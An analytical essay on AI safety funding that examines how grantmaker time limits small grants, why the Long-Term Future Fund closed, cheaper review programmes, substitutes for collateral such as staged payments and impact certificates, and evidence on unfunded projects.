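The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a small funder that grew out of the Long-Term Future Fund, describes how it evaluates applications in *Our grantmaking process*. One manager assesses each application, writes up its benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scores it from -5 to +5. Other managers read the application and the assessment and add their own scores. If the average passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3, other reviewers check the application further. Few of these steps take much less time when the applicant asks for less money.

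Legal and payment work may be the hardest cost to reduce. One reader of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* commented that a funder's legal and operating costs rise roughly in line with the number of grants, regardless of size. Grants to individuals, grants abroad and grants with conditions cost extra. Many grants to independent researchers fit at least one of these categories, so a small one can take more paperwork than a large grant to a university.

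Applicants have fixed costs too. Exponent Philanthropy's *Why Your Net Grant Matters* defines a "net grant" as the grant minus the cost of getting it. A reader added that the calculation should include failed applications, since someone who wins one grant in three writes three applications for each success. Neill (2020), in *46% of grants cost more than they're worth*, based that figure on estimated staff costs at 29 British foundations and the assumption that volunteers worked one day a week. The figure is a rough guess about charities in general. In AI safety, the founders of grantmaking.ai complain in *We're building grantmaking.ai* that applicants answer slightly different versions of the same questions on several forms, and that each funder then checks the same facts from scratch.

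Measurements of the hours involved are hard to find. Outside the field, MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* reports that a first reading of more than 2,900 applications in 2025 would have taken over 190 hours by hand, or about four minutes each, and that an AI tool halved the time. Four minutes may be enough to reject a hopeless application, but not to decide to fund an unknown applicant. In the Long-Term Future Fund's early years, one of its managers guessed that vetting such an applicant properly took at least five hours beyond reading the form, and often ten.

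Staff numbers give a cruder estimate of the time spent per grant. Coefficient Giving has 43 people on the teams that make its AI grants, according to Manifund, and it listed 232 grants in 2025. That is about 370 working hours per grant, including time spent on rejected proposals, advice to grantees and searches for founders. The real figure was lower if the teams have grown since then. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which has about one full-time member of staff, has made more than 150 grants since September 2023, or one for about every 40 working hours. Funders evidently have a lot of choice about how much time to spend on each grant.

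### What a grantmaker's hour is worth

Take a funder with a limited budget and a limited number of staff hours. A project costs m dollars, takes h hours to examine and would do an amount of good v. Let λ (lambda) be the good that one spare dollar would do elsewhere, and μ (mu) the good that one spare hour would do. Funding the project uses up m dollars and h hours, which could have done λm + μh of good in other projects. The funder should therefore go ahead only if

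v ≥ λm + μh

Dividing both sides by m gives the good that each dollar has to do:

v/m ≥ λ + μh/m

If h stays the same while m shrinks, the last term grows, so a small project must do more good per dollar than a large one to be worth funding. In practice the funder spends the hours before it knows v, so it has to rely on a forecast, and h should include the time spent on similar applications that it rejects.

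Muehlhauser's recruiting post suggests a value for μ. Muehlhauser wrote that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Over 2,000 working hours, that is about $15,000 an hour. If only hours are scarce, a spare dollar is worth nothing, so λ is zero. A $50,000 grant that takes 20 hours must then do as much good as $300,000 of Coefficient's ordinary grants, or six times as much per dollar.

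But Muehlhauser also wrote that without the extra grantmaker the money would usually sit in an account for another year, and money that waits a year still has some value. If the delay costs a fifth of the good it could do (an invented figure), a spare dollar is worth 0.8 of an ordinary grant dollar, and an hour is worth a fifth of $15,000, or $3,000. The same $50,000 grant now has to do only twice as much good per dollar as an ordinary grant. This table gives the multiple for grants of different sizes:

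| Size of grant | 20 hours, unspent money worthless | 20 hours, delay costs a fifth | 1 hour, delay costs a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 60 | 12.8 | 1.4 |
| $50,000 | 6 | 2 | 0.86 |
| $300,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |
| $1 million | 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

The $15,000 figure is uncertain. Coefficient's forecast for 2026 comes to $23 million for each of the 43 people on its AI teams, so $30 million is on the high side but plausible. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026), Julian Hazell, who had just left Coefficient after two and a half years, suggests $10 million to $30 million a year, depending on the employer and the person's seniority. He also guesses that he spent a third of his time there on work other than making grants, such as advising grantees and hiring. At $10 million a year, an hour would be worth a third as much, and the extra hurdle for small grants would shrink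 by two-thirds.

Small grants may do enough good per dollar to justify the time spent examining them. A reader of *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026), an advice essay for new grantmakers, argued in the comments that $5,000 or $10,000 to help someone write a paper or try a small experiment can do as much good as another $200,000 elsewhere, which is 20 to 40 times as much per dollar. Such grants would easily pass the test if delay reduces the money's value by a fifth, even after 20 hours of study, but they would narrowly fail if unspent money were worthless.

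Even then, small projects have to compete for the grantmaker's time. The essay's advice is to look for large projects far above the funder's bar. Finding a $1 million project that does ten times as much good as the bar requires creates a surplus worth $9 million, while funding a project of the same size at 1.5 times the bar creates only $500,000. By the same arithmetic, a $10,000 grant that does 20 times as much good as the bar requires creates $190,000. If all three take equally long to examine, a grantmaker with enough large projects will never get to the small one, even though it does the most good per dollar.

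A busy funder can either ignore small proposals or examine them briefly. *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (2022), by a part-time manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, argues for examining them briefly. Clearly good and clearly bad proposals need little study. Most of the others would turn out to be slightly above or below the bar for funding, so a wrong decision does little harm. The manager concluded that spending an hour to improve the use of thousands of dollars can still be a poor use of the hour.

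If a funder examines grants only briefly and becomes known as easy to fool, it will attract applicants who want to fool it. Brief examination also works badly for projects that could do harm. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* advises betting on little evidence only when the worst likely outcome is wasted money.

A long first examination can also save work later, because the funder already knows the group when its grant comes up for renewal. In 2019, Coefficient made a first grant of $250,000 to a side project run by some students. That project became MATS, which trains AI safety researchers and now takes about 100 people at a time. Hazell quotes Coefficient's chief executive on this example, which is a success chosen in hindsight. Still, a funder that considers only the first grant when deciding whether an examination is worthwhile will turn away too many beginners.

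### How large the grants are

If staff time limits the biggest funders, their grants should be large, and they are:

| Funder | Average grant | Grants counted |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1.8 million | 232 in 2025 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $390,000 | 88 in 2025 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $370,000 | 27, announced in 2025 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $58,000 | 20 in 2025 |
| Manifund | $42,000 | 167 from January to October 2026 |
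| BlueDot Impact | $8,100 | 1,473, up to late November 2026 |

The average Coefficient grant is more than 200 times as large as the average BlueDot grant. The BlueDot figure comes from the totals in BlueDot's *Grants*, which include biosecurity, and the other figures come from Manifund.

These averages include both renewals and first grants, and renewals for big organisations can raise them a lot without showing how a funder treats newcomers. They also reflect what each funder aims to support. Schmidt Sciences mostly supports university researchers, and a university project with several staff costs more than six months of one person's work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes fairly large grants with very little full-time assessment. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists twelve part-time evaluators for the whole round, or about seven grants per evaluator.

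Changes at Coefficient are better evidence. It closed one route for outside applicants, an open call for AI governance proposals, to free staff for what Muehlhauser calls strategy-driven work: deciding what the field lacks, finding a founder and helping to set up the organisation. In September 2026 it kept another route open by handing its programme for people changing careers, along with a grant to pay for it, to BlueDot, which handles small grants more cheaply.

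Coefficient's public list for 2026 has only 88 grants so far, averaging about $3.3 million. That would fit a move towards larger grants, but the average may change a lot because grants are added to the list months late and some very large ones are missing.

### Are there too few grantmakers?

Hazell estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide were examining and recommending AI safety grants full time, or 70 to 90 including programme leaders and advisers. He spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. The staff figures in Manifund's bulletin add up to about 140, but they include people in operations and communications. By either count, no more than about 140 people decide where well over a billion dollars goes.

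Hazell's most useful evidence is that, at work, he regularly came across proposals that looked good enough to fund but that Coefficient rejected, or left waiting too long, mainly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. This is direct testimony that the time needed to examine grants keeps out some worthwhile projects. However, it comes from one team, and from someone who was urging readers to become grantmakers. He also does not say how large the neglected proposals were.

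A reader of Muehlhauser's post doubted the shortage. The reader estimated that the field had about 1,400 full-time workers and 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker. If a typical organisation has about ten people, each grantmaker would handle only about three organisations. The reader added that many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and need no grants, and that renewals should be quick.

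A grantmaker at Coefficient replied that the estimate of 1,400 was too low, and that it should count everyone who could do useful work if funded, not just those already working. The grantmaker added that setting up new organisations takes a lot of time, and that even a renewal can involve advice on strategy and hiring. The objector was not convinced, arguing that nearly anyone could work on AI safety in principle, and that a field with more money than good projects might do better if some grantmakers went back to research.

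The objection is fair against a general appeal for more grantmakers, but it is weaker when applied to small projects, because the ratio of 28 workers per grantmaker counts only people who already have funding. One person applying for $20,000 needs a decision just as a ten-person organisation does, and the many unsuccessful applicants take up grantmakers' time without being counted among the 1,400. Applications per grantmaker, sorted by size, would be a better measure.

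Coefficient extended its hiring deadline in May because it had too few applications, yet more than 1,500 people applied, according to a rejection letter that one candidate later posted. Muehlhauser explained in the comments that hiring rounds often end with too few people who seem to be above the bar, based on the limited time both sides put in, and that managers have little time for new staff. Several readers thought the bar was too high if the alternative was to leave millions of dollars unspent. Some of the rejected candidates may be good grantmakers whom Coefficient could not recognise without a longer assessment, much like the sound firms that banks refuse.

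More staff would not necessarily help people who want small grants. Muehlhauser expected the new hires on at least one team to spend most of their time on strategy and searching for founders, which take more hours per dollar than answering applications. That may well be the best use of their time, but it would do little to shorten Coefficient's queue of unsolicited proposals.

### Why the Long-Term Future Fund closed

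From 2017 the Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total, or about $43,000 each, and applicants did not need an introduction. Its managers had other jobs, often in the kind of work they funded. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), by a former chair, describes how accepting applications all year round strained the managers, who had more applications to assess and many separate deadlines instead of one busy period per round that they could plan for. The collapse of FTX then brought more applicants and harder choices. The fund made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024, but only 20 in 2025.

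The LTFF's managers announced in August 2026 that they were stepping down and closing the fund. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), the outgoing head, who did not speak for the other managers, gave several reasons, including that other funders had started to make many grants in the same areas and that the managers had other work they considered more valuable. One of the managers, Oliver Habryka, had just started Lightcone Commons.

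Legal complications were another reason. The fund belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that was responsible for every grant. Most grants caused no difficulty, but many of the ones the outgoing head was most excited about went to individuals, companies or work close to policy. These took a disproportionate amount of time and exposed the charity to more risk. Over time, the head began to consider only grants the charity could comfortably handle. The head thought this policy was reasonable for the charity but did not want to keep working under it.

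This is the clearest case in AI safety of processing costs affecting which projects a funder will consider. The cost depended on the type of recipient rather than the size of the grant. A count of rejections would miss this effect, because proposals that managers have learned not to encourage are never formally rejected.

In the same announcement, the outgoing head disputed the usual view that "evaluator hours" are the main obstacle to spending billions well. The head thought the field more urgently needed people who notice important ideas that others overlook and then act on them, and that full-time grantmakers may be badly placed to do so because they spend little time building organisations or doing technical work. But the head also wrote that dedicated staff were especially useful for getting through small grants. More evaluator hours might therefore help someone waiting to hear about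 $30,000 a great deal, even if they did little to improve a $50 million strategy.

Of the roughly $3.7 million the fund left, about $2.8 million is going to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. In *Transformative AI Fund*, EA Funds promises early, fast grants, typically between $10,000 and $150,000, with applications always open. The charity is also working on easier procedures for the grants that caused trouble. Unlike its predecessor, the new fund has a full-time head. But on 1 November, nearly three months after it opened, it had published no grants and was warning on its application form of delays beyond the stated six to eight weeks.

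### Cheaper ways to decide

Two programmes in 2026 show that a funder can examine small projects much more cheaply. In July, grantmaking.ai ran the first, a $1 million round for grants of $5,000 to $50,000, which its founders consider hard for large funders to assess at a reasonable cost. Individuals could apply without setting up a legal entity, according to the terms on Manifund, which handled the payments. Three reviewers had about two weeks between the priority deadline and the final decisions. Grantees had to post public progress updates every three months.

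The round drew 581 applications and funded 33, about 18 applications per grant, with an average grant of about $30,000. If screening took half an hour per application (nobody has published the real figure), each grant required nearly nine hours. At the $15,000 an hour that Coefficient's time is worth, that would be more than four times the value of the grant. Coefficient would be right not to run such a round. Reviewers who would not otherwise be moving $30 million a year can run it because their time is worth far less, so small projects can still get funding elsewhere if the field's largest funder stops supporting them.

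The applicants' time was a larger expense. If each spent four hours on the form, together they spent about 70 hours per funded project. At $50 an hour, that is $3,500, or 12 per cent of the average grant. Shortening the form or making clear early on who has no chance would save more time than speeding up the reviews.

Reviewers endorsed 91 applications, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from the round. An endorsement after a quick look does not prove that a project is good. But the round used up its whole $1 million, which suggests that more reviewers alone would not have produced more grants. The organisers had hoped to give out about $1 million a month if the first round went well, but by 1 November they had not announced a second.

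ACX Grants, which the blog Astral Codex Ten runs for projects of many kinds, funded 42 of 654 applications in 2025, about one in 16. According to *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), some good ideas went unfunded because the evaluators could not study them deeply enough to feel comfortable, and others because there was not enough money.

BlueDot has reduced the work of examining a grant the most. Its *Rapid Grants* offer up to $20,000 through a form that takes about 15 minutes, with a decision in five days on average. By late November 2026 it had awarded $4.3 million in more than 1,350 of these grants, or about $3,200 each. Larger grants get more scrutiny. BlueDot's grants for people changing careers, which average about $63,000, have a 45-minute form. When the limit for Rapid Grants was still $10,000, BlueDot wrote in *We’ve given out $50,000 in Rapid Grants* that it might add a short call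 for anything above $5,000. BlueDot makes a single payment after its checks, and the recipient sends a short report within 60 days of finishing.

Manifund estimates that BlueDot's grants take up about one full-time person's work. If that is right, each grant in 2026 took little more than an hour of staff time, including time spent on refusals, and BlueDot granted about $6,500 per hour of staff time. Coefficient's AI teams are on course for about $11,600 an hour, a small gap given how much larger Coefficient's grants are. The estimate for BlueDot is uncertain because it has about 20 staff and none has a job title that mentions grants. If three of them worked full time on grants, the figure would be about $2,200 an hour, which is still enough to make small grants practical.

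Funders therefore largely choose how much time they spend examining a grant. A funder can spend an hour on a $3,000 grant and several weeks on a $3 million one, and then small projects don't have to be much better than large ones to deserve support. BlueDot's speed and volume don't show whether its quick decisions are good.

BlueDot avoids some of the examination work that is harder to reduce by narrowing who can apply. It cannot send money to 23 countries and territories, including India and China, so researchers there are excluded whatever the merits of their projects. Elsewhere, applicants do not need to have taken a BlueDot course, but people who have taken or taught one, or who are active in the field's community, are more likely to get a Rapid Grant. BlueDot may already know a good deal about those people before they apply. An hour may not be enough to assess a capable applicant it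 does not know.

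## What can a researcher offer in place of collateral?

A bank that knows little about a small firm may still lend to it if the owner pledges a house. A grantmaker couldn't use such a pledge, because a grant creates no debt to secure. But collateral does more for a bank than cover its losses, and funders need some of the same help.

### What a pledge does for a lender

A lender can sell pledged property to recover some of a bad loan, but a grant funder has no collateral to sell. The funder may demand the return of money that a grantee misused or never spent, but can't recover money spent on honest work that led nowhere.

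A pledge also sorts applicants, because those with risky projects turn it down, as in Bester's model. A grantmaker may need this test even more than a bank does. A bank's risky borrower profits only if the project succeeds, but a grantee draws the same salary whether the project is good or bad, so an applicant who privately doubts the plan has no financial reason to withdraw it.

A borrower who could lose a house pledged as collateral has a reason to work hard after the loan arrives. Grantmakers want researchers to have a similar incentive, since they rarely see what a lone researcher does all day.

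A researcher without usable collateral can still offer something that helps funders tell good applicants from bad, or that gives the researcher a reason to do the work well. To help funders tell applicants apart, it must be easier to offer for people with strong projects than for people with weak ones.

### Jobs, papers and acquaintances

If an applicant has a post at a university or a company, that employer has already done some of the vetting, runs a payroll and can account for the money. Some funders require this kind of affiliation, and Manifund lists two recent examples. Mercor, a company whose platform supplies human experts, committed $5 million to safety research in September 2026 but pays only institutions, and only for applicants in the United States or Britain. AI Forge, an American government programme, was inviting proposals only from US universities, for awards of about $1.5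 million.

A good position is fair evidence of a researcher's ability and means they have a reputation to protect, but it is little evidence that they believe in the project. Requiring one excludes people between jobs and people whose questions don't fit any department.

A grantmaker can learn more about the project from published work, if they find it. The Corrigibility Research Fund is a small fund for research on AI systems that help people oversee and correct them. Its manager, the alignment researcher Max Harms, gave $20,000 to a new research group whose founder had written a paper on the subject. In *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1*, Harms admits missing that paper when it came out. Beginners have no papers to show, and neither do people whose employers keep their work secret.

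Writing a good proposal used to be a modest test of an applicant, because it took some knowledge and several days. AI tools have made it much easier. In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* (2026), Harms counts obvious AI writing against an applicant, partly because it may mean the person lacks skill or motivation. Harms regrets that this also hurts brilliant outsiders who don't know how to write a convincing application, but sees no way to avoid it.

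Harms therefore finds that funders often give more weight to who the applicant is than to what the application contains. Harms calls the drawback a "streetlamp effect", in which money goes to people who are already visible and the field becomes insular.

References from trusted people are another substitute. FAR.AI runs a grant programme with $12 million from Coefficient Giving. According to its page *Grantmaking*, it considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it has limited capacity to evaluate applicants. It said it planned to invite public proposals soon. The programme is meant for independent researchers as well as academics, but the grants on the page went to people at universities, including Berkeley and ETH Zurich.

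A referee is like the guarantor of a loan, but risks the funder's trust instead of money. The referee may also know things that no application would reveal. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, one of the people Manifund had given a grantmaking budget, granted $100,000 to the project that became Timaeus. According to Manifund, he had mentored one of its researchers and knew the work of others on the team. He would have needed much longer to evaluate the same plan from a stranger.

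Nominations exclude capable people who know nobody the funder trusts, and those people can't quickly change that. An open call can reach them if it includes some conversation with applicants. Harms took applications by email, and the eight successful ones included those from an engineer in Tokyo and a philosophy graduate in Beijing working with an economist at Princeton. Several grantees first sent weak proposals, then sent much better ones after Harms commented. Rewriting a proposal is a small but useful test, since people who only want the money are less likely to bother.

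Other applicants have no legal entity that can receive a grant. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives funds on behalf of such projects. Donors can then claim a tax deduction, and the funder has an organisation to hold responsible. By 2024 Manifund was informally sponsoring many projects on its site and discussing a formal service with several groups. Sponsorship gives the funder some oversight of spending, but it is little evidence of quality, because a charity can process payments for mediocre projects as easily as for good ones. It can also fail the individuals who need it most. The Long-Term Future Fund had difficulties with grants to individuals while operating inside a charity that had to answer for every payment.

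### Payment in stages and work without pay

A funder can give the researcher something to lose by holding back part of the grant. Suppose it pays $10,000 of a $40,000 grant at the start and the rest after two months of good progress. Someone with no serious plan can waste only $10,000, and an honest grantee has a $30,000 incentive to make progress. This is the closest a grant comes to recovering a loss, but it only limits the loss and doesn't return any money already spent.

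One large grant in Manifund's 2023 programme worked roughly this way. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 for computing and other costs of language model research, then another $200,000 two months later after seeing what the team had done. BlueDot's Incubator Week, a five-day programme, offers up to $200,000 to founders whose pitch it backs, and pays within two weeks of good progress.

Paying a grant in stages requires someone to review the project again, which is hard to justify for a $5,000 grant. Researchers also can't easily leave a job or sign a lease with only two months' funding, so those with dependants may refuse terms that a recent graduate would accept.

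The most demanding thing a researcher can offer is work already done without pay. Harms's ideal applicant is a relative outsider who was interested in corrigibility before the fund existed. The timing is good evidence of real interest, because the applicant can't have taken up the subject to win a grant that didn't yet exist. One of the fund's $20,000 grants went to the founder of a robotics company who had paid for two AI alignment projects with his own money that year. Another grantee had started on corrigibility for a graduate thesis and had been discussing it with Harms since March.

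A milder version is to accept low pay. The Long-Term Future Fund commonly offered new, unproven grantees about 70 per cent of what it thought they would earn in industry. Someone who could earn $150,000 would give up $45,000 a year, which few people would do for a subject that bored them. Whether or not the fund intended it, the discount tends to select for commitment but not for talent, since a devoted but mediocre researcher will accept it too.

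Unpaid work excludes people without savings, much as collateral excludes borrowers without a house to pledge. Six months without income might take $20,000 of savings. The burden is heavier than collateral in one respect, because a sound borrower repays the loan and keeps the house, while a good researcher never recovers the lost income unless somebody later decides to pay for the work.

### Why most safety research has no shares to sell

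New technology companies often have no collateral either, so they sell shares in their future profits. Most safety research will never make a profit, because anyone can use the results without paying. A researcher who found a reliable way to detect when an AI model is hiding its aims could charge for it only by restricting who may use it, which would take away much of its safety benefit.

Some safety work has paying customers, and funding for it is growing. Halcyon Futures provides venture capital, and BlueDot's seed grants can sometimes go to companies. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving expects its investments in AI and biosecurity companies to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. Coefficient Giving donates the shares by default to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity, to avoid having a financial stake in companies that its AI policy grants might affect.

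Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, argues in *What happened to impact markets* (2026) that people with charitable aims should start companies more often. Company law already has settled ways to divide ownership and reward early backers, while a charity has no shares to divide. A large foundation could act as the customer by offering the company a prize or promising to buy what it makes.

Without a buyer like that, a company has to make what ordinary customers will buy. A bank will pay for a tool that stops its chatbot from leaking account details, because a leak would hurt it. It has little reason to pay for a study of whether systems ten times as capable would deceive their overseers, and an AI company has even less reason to pay for proof that its own product is dangerous. A founder who meant to do both kinds of work will be under pressure to move staff to whatever sells. Investors who don't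 need a return, such as Coefficient, can relieve that pressure for a while, but the company will need revenue or more investors once that money runs out.

### How to borrow against a prize

Retroactive funding pays for work already done, according to how valuable it proved. It could give public research something like a future income. Hypercerts' *Retrospective Impact Funding*, which promotes a system for recording and funding such work, compares this to borrowing, since a person who can reasonably expect payment later can start work now.

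A researcher who needs rent money this month still has to find someone to advance it. Impact certificates are one solution. Manifund's *Impact certificates* describes a version in which a researcher posts a proposal with the minimum funding it needs. Investors bid for shares in the project, and the work goes ahead if the bids reach that minimum. They can trade their shares while the researcher works. Afterwards, a funder decides what the results are worth and offers to buy the shares at that price. The researcher can also keep some shares and sell them to the funder then.

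Suppose a researcher needs $20,000 to develop a safety test, and a foundation has said it would pay $80,000 for one that works. (All the figures here are invented.) An investor thinks the test has a 50 per cent chance of working, so the whole certificate is worth $40,000 on average. To make up for the risk and the wait, the investor wants an average gain of 20 per cent, which means getting back $24,000 on average, and so asks for 60 per cent of the shares. If the test works, the investor receives $48,000 and the researcher $32,000. If it fails, the foundation pays nothing and the investor loses the $20,000.

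The investor now bears the risk of loss and has a strong reason to examine the researcher carefully. The researcher has a reason to do good work, and keeping 40 per cent of the shares also signals confidence. But the foundation pays $40,000 on average for work that cost $20,000. A plain grant would have been cheaper if the foundation could have recognised the good proposal at the start. The scheme makes sense for a funder only if its staff have too little time to examine proposals or if investors are better at it.

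It also depends on whether the investor trusts the foundation to pay. The foundation might run out of money, lose interest or disagree about whether the test is any good:

| Chance that the foundation pays for a test that works | Average value of the whole certificate | Share the investor needs for $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $40,000 | 60% |
| 80% | $32,000 | 75% |
| 60% | $24,000 | 100% |
| 50% | $20,000 | No deal, even for 100% |

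At 60 per cent the researcher must sell every share and no longer has any financial reason to do the work well. At 50 per cent the project doesn't happen, although the project itself hasn't changed.

### What the trials found

The Corrigibility Research Fund is the clearest current example of retroactive funding in AI safety. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) promised at least $100,000 in prizes for work done during 2026, with no application needed, and about as much in ordinary grants. Harms reported in a comment on the announcement that the first $27,000 went to six researchers. Harms had also set aside prize money for a critic of corrigibility, which is some reassurance that researchers don't have to agree with the judge to win. The fund announced another $48,000 on 30 September, more than the $40,000 it had planned, and hopes to award over $60,000 in December.

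So far the fund has kept its promises, but its prizes are small for anyone who wants to borrow against them. The first six averaged $4,500, while the median applicant for a grant from the fund asked for $25,000. The same work can win again in later rounds, but Harms warns that the fund's long-term future is not guaranteed, and Lightcone Infrastructure, the charity that houses it, has the final say on every prize. The announcement encourages researchers to team up with investors on something like the certificate model, but an investor who paid for a typical $25,000 project would need several average-sized prizes to break even.

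For now, the prizes mostly reward people who could afford to do the work anyway. The fund can better address this by using a grant to start the work and a prize to support it more fully once it has proved good, which requires no outside investor.

Manifund has tried impact certificates several times since 2023, mostly outside AI safety. The first trial paid $31,000 to 18 forecasting projects, according to Manifund's *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders*. The process worked from start to finish, though Manifund thought the projects were slightly worse than those in an earlier round of ordinary grants.

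A larger trial in 2024 offered investors shares in projects that had applied to ACX Grants but not received a direct grant. Investors put about $50,000 into 12 projects, while direct grants gave $1.35 million to 33. Raising the $50,000 took some effort. Partway through, Manifund recruited 24 people and gave each of them $500 of a donor's money to invest, and this group allocated about $17,000. Many participants found the auctions and share prices confusing. The trial was a hard test of the idea because the most obviously good projects had already received grants.

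In a third trial, for projects that served users of a prediction website, the best work had attracted no investment beforehand. Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked as well. The judges also grew tired of judging, and fewer took part each month. By May 2024, Manifund had found no case in which certificates led to better funding decisions.

Chen, who founded Manifund to promote impact markets, wrote in 2026 that the plan to prove their value through small trials "didn't pan out" because they aren't worth the complication at that scale. The admission is more credible because Chen has good reason to want them to succeed. Chen still thinks they could work well with far more money, but no trial has tested that. Nobody signed up when Chen proposed a conference session in 2026 on the future of impact markets.

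The trials were also a weak test of the profit motive because, for legal reasons, investors on Manifund could use their winnings only for charity. A person who put $1,000 into a certificate was effectively donating it in the hope of having more to give later.

### Why thin prize money is hard to pledge

Manifund found funders the hardest participants to recruit, because most donors prefer to pay for future work. Those who joined the 2024 trial could value each project however they liked. There were five possible buyers, and several were interested in quite different subjects, so a project might have only one or two realistic buyers.

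A large advertised prize can also be worth much less than it seems. AI Alignment Awards offered up to $100,000 in a contest on corrigibility and a related problem, but warned that most prizes would be between $1,000 and $20,000. It received 118 entries, and the AI Alignment Awards results list seven main prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and five of $1,000. Even if all seven had been worth $16,000, the average entry would have earned less than $1,000, so an investor who knew nothing else about an entrant should not have paid more than that.

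Funders may also have to judge a project before there is much evidence of its value. A reader of *Invest in ACX Grants projects* (2024) pointed out that one project was a graduate degree, whose value would be much clearer in five or ten years but hardly clearer after one. Safety research often has the same problem. After a year, a judge can see whether a paper is careful and whether other people use its methods, but not whether it helped prevent a disaster. Investors then have to predict the judge's taste as well as the quality of the research.

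OscarD (2026), in *AI safety prizes*, suggests prizes mainly for things that judges can check against a specification, such as devices to verify what a data centre is computing. Policy research is a poor fit because it is hard to say objectively which ideas were good. OscarD also notes that prizes discourage researchers from sharing early results with rivals, and don't help people who can't afford to fund their own work or are too cautious to risk it. Some researchers lost grants when FTX collapsed, so the prize money should sit with a reputable body that is very unlikely to go bankrupt.

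### Where the comparison with collateral breaks down

A funder could offer every applicant either $30,000 now or $15,000 now plus another $40,000 if a panel later judges the results good. Applicants who think they have more than a 37.5% chance of success would expect to get more money from the second offer. The choice would sort applicants by their confidence, much as the choice of loans does in Bester's model.

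It would have the same flaw. A researcher who needs $25,000 to live on must take the first offer, however good the project is, and the funder could easily mistake that need for doubt about the project. The comparison with collateral is strongest here. A test that relies on what people can afford to risk, whether a house or half a year's income, will exclude some sound projects because the people proposing them have too little money.

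A bank that holds a house worth more than the loan hardly needs to understand the borrower's business, because it will get its money back even if the business fails. But nothing a researcher can offer will remove a funder's need to assess the research. A famous professor with excellent references, who has already worked for a year without pay, may still propose a study that isn't worth doing, and a funder can only find out by having somebody judge the study.

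## Are good projects going unfunded?

Grantmakers are short of time, and applicants without credentials, contacts or savings have few ways to prove themselves quickly. As a result, some good projects very likely go unfunded. Whether they add up to a funding gap depends on what happened to the rejected applicants, which funders rarely publish.

Projects that narrowly miss funding are, on their own, weak evidence of a funding gap. If the quality of proposals falls gradually, the best rejected project will always be almost as good as the worst accepted one, however well the funder chooses its threshold. Stronger evidence would be capable people leaving the field because their money ran out, small extra sums making a large difference, or some kinds of applicant having to be much better than others to get the same grant.

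### Projects near the line

The Long-Term Future Fund used to publish lists of grants it had narrowly accepted or narrowly rejected, with details changed to hide who had applied. One list, which followed two others from 2023, has nine entries, ranging from $6,000 to $175,000. Together they total $566,000, less than a third of Coefficient's average grant in 2025. The smallest would pay a published researcher with a full-time industry job to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with short, readable programs. Another, for $65,000, would support three people for three months to build a test of whether language models pursue goals.

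All nine look competent from their descriptions. But the fund published the list to attract donations, and it mixed grants it had made with applications it had refused. Because it changed the details, nobody can check what the projects achieved. The entries also describe the applicants' achievements at length but barely indicate why the managers hesitated.

In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), a part-time evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, recalls struggling to find worthy applications in 2021. By 2024 he found plenty, and in 2025 he found even more, many from groups whose needs were outgrowing the fund.

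The fund's spending fits that account. In 2024 it expected to give $5 million to $15 million and gave almost $20 million. In 2025 it recommended $34 million against an upper estimate of $20 million, and in 2026 it recommended $63 million against an upper estimate of $28 million, according to Manifund. A second donor joined in 2026, so new money may explain that year's jump as much as better applications do.

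Mowshowitz also warns against reading too much into the evaluators' choices. They had no time to investigate every promising application seriously and relied heavily on rules of thumb. Other funders may already have refused a project that is easy to understand but still lacks money. Mowshowitz therefore advises donors to look for projects that others have not noticed.

After the 2025 round, the fund calculated where a larger budget would have gone, based on how much evaluators valued each additional dollar to each applicant. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) divides an extra $15 million among 55 applications, with a median of $180,000. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) does the same with $10 million and more than 50 applications. So the evaluators saw no sharp drop in quality below the funding line. But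 they had less reason to think hard about money they did not have, and most of the recipients were established organisations.

One of the 55 was Timaeus, which would have received another $450,000. By July 2026 it had merged into Resolution, which had a $160 million grant. Timaeus may well have been short of money in 2025, but it is hard to call such a brief shortage a lasting failure.

### When the money runs out

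Arkose was a small nonprofit that tried to interest experienced machine-learning professionals in AI safety. *Arkose is closing* explains that the organisation shut in 2025 for lack of funding. Its staff had spoken one to one with 311 people since December 2023. About half gave feedback straight after the first call, and 78 per cent of those said the call had sped up their involvement in the field. Over its last year, Arkose applied to all the major funders interested in this kind of work and to several minor ones, but it got little feedback and often none.

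A funder could reasonably have refused to fund Arkose. People tend to be polite after a friendly call, and the announcement has no figures on how many of the 311 changed jobs or published safety research. Arkose's staff guessed that funders may also have worried that clumsy outreach would put senior people off. But because the funders gave no explanation, outsiders can't tell whether they decided carefully or hastily.

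Other groups have warned that their money was running out and survived. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts*, which estimate what extra donations would change for particular projects, covered several of them in mid-2026. Apart Research, which had appealed for help in 2025 because its funding was about to expire, was still running with about four full-time staff. The Center on Long-Term Risk was in no danger of closing, but it still hadn't raised most of the $400,000 it had asked for, and its plan to hire up to three empirical researchers depended on that money. Outsiders seldom notice a shortage like this because it slows a group's growth but doesn't close it.

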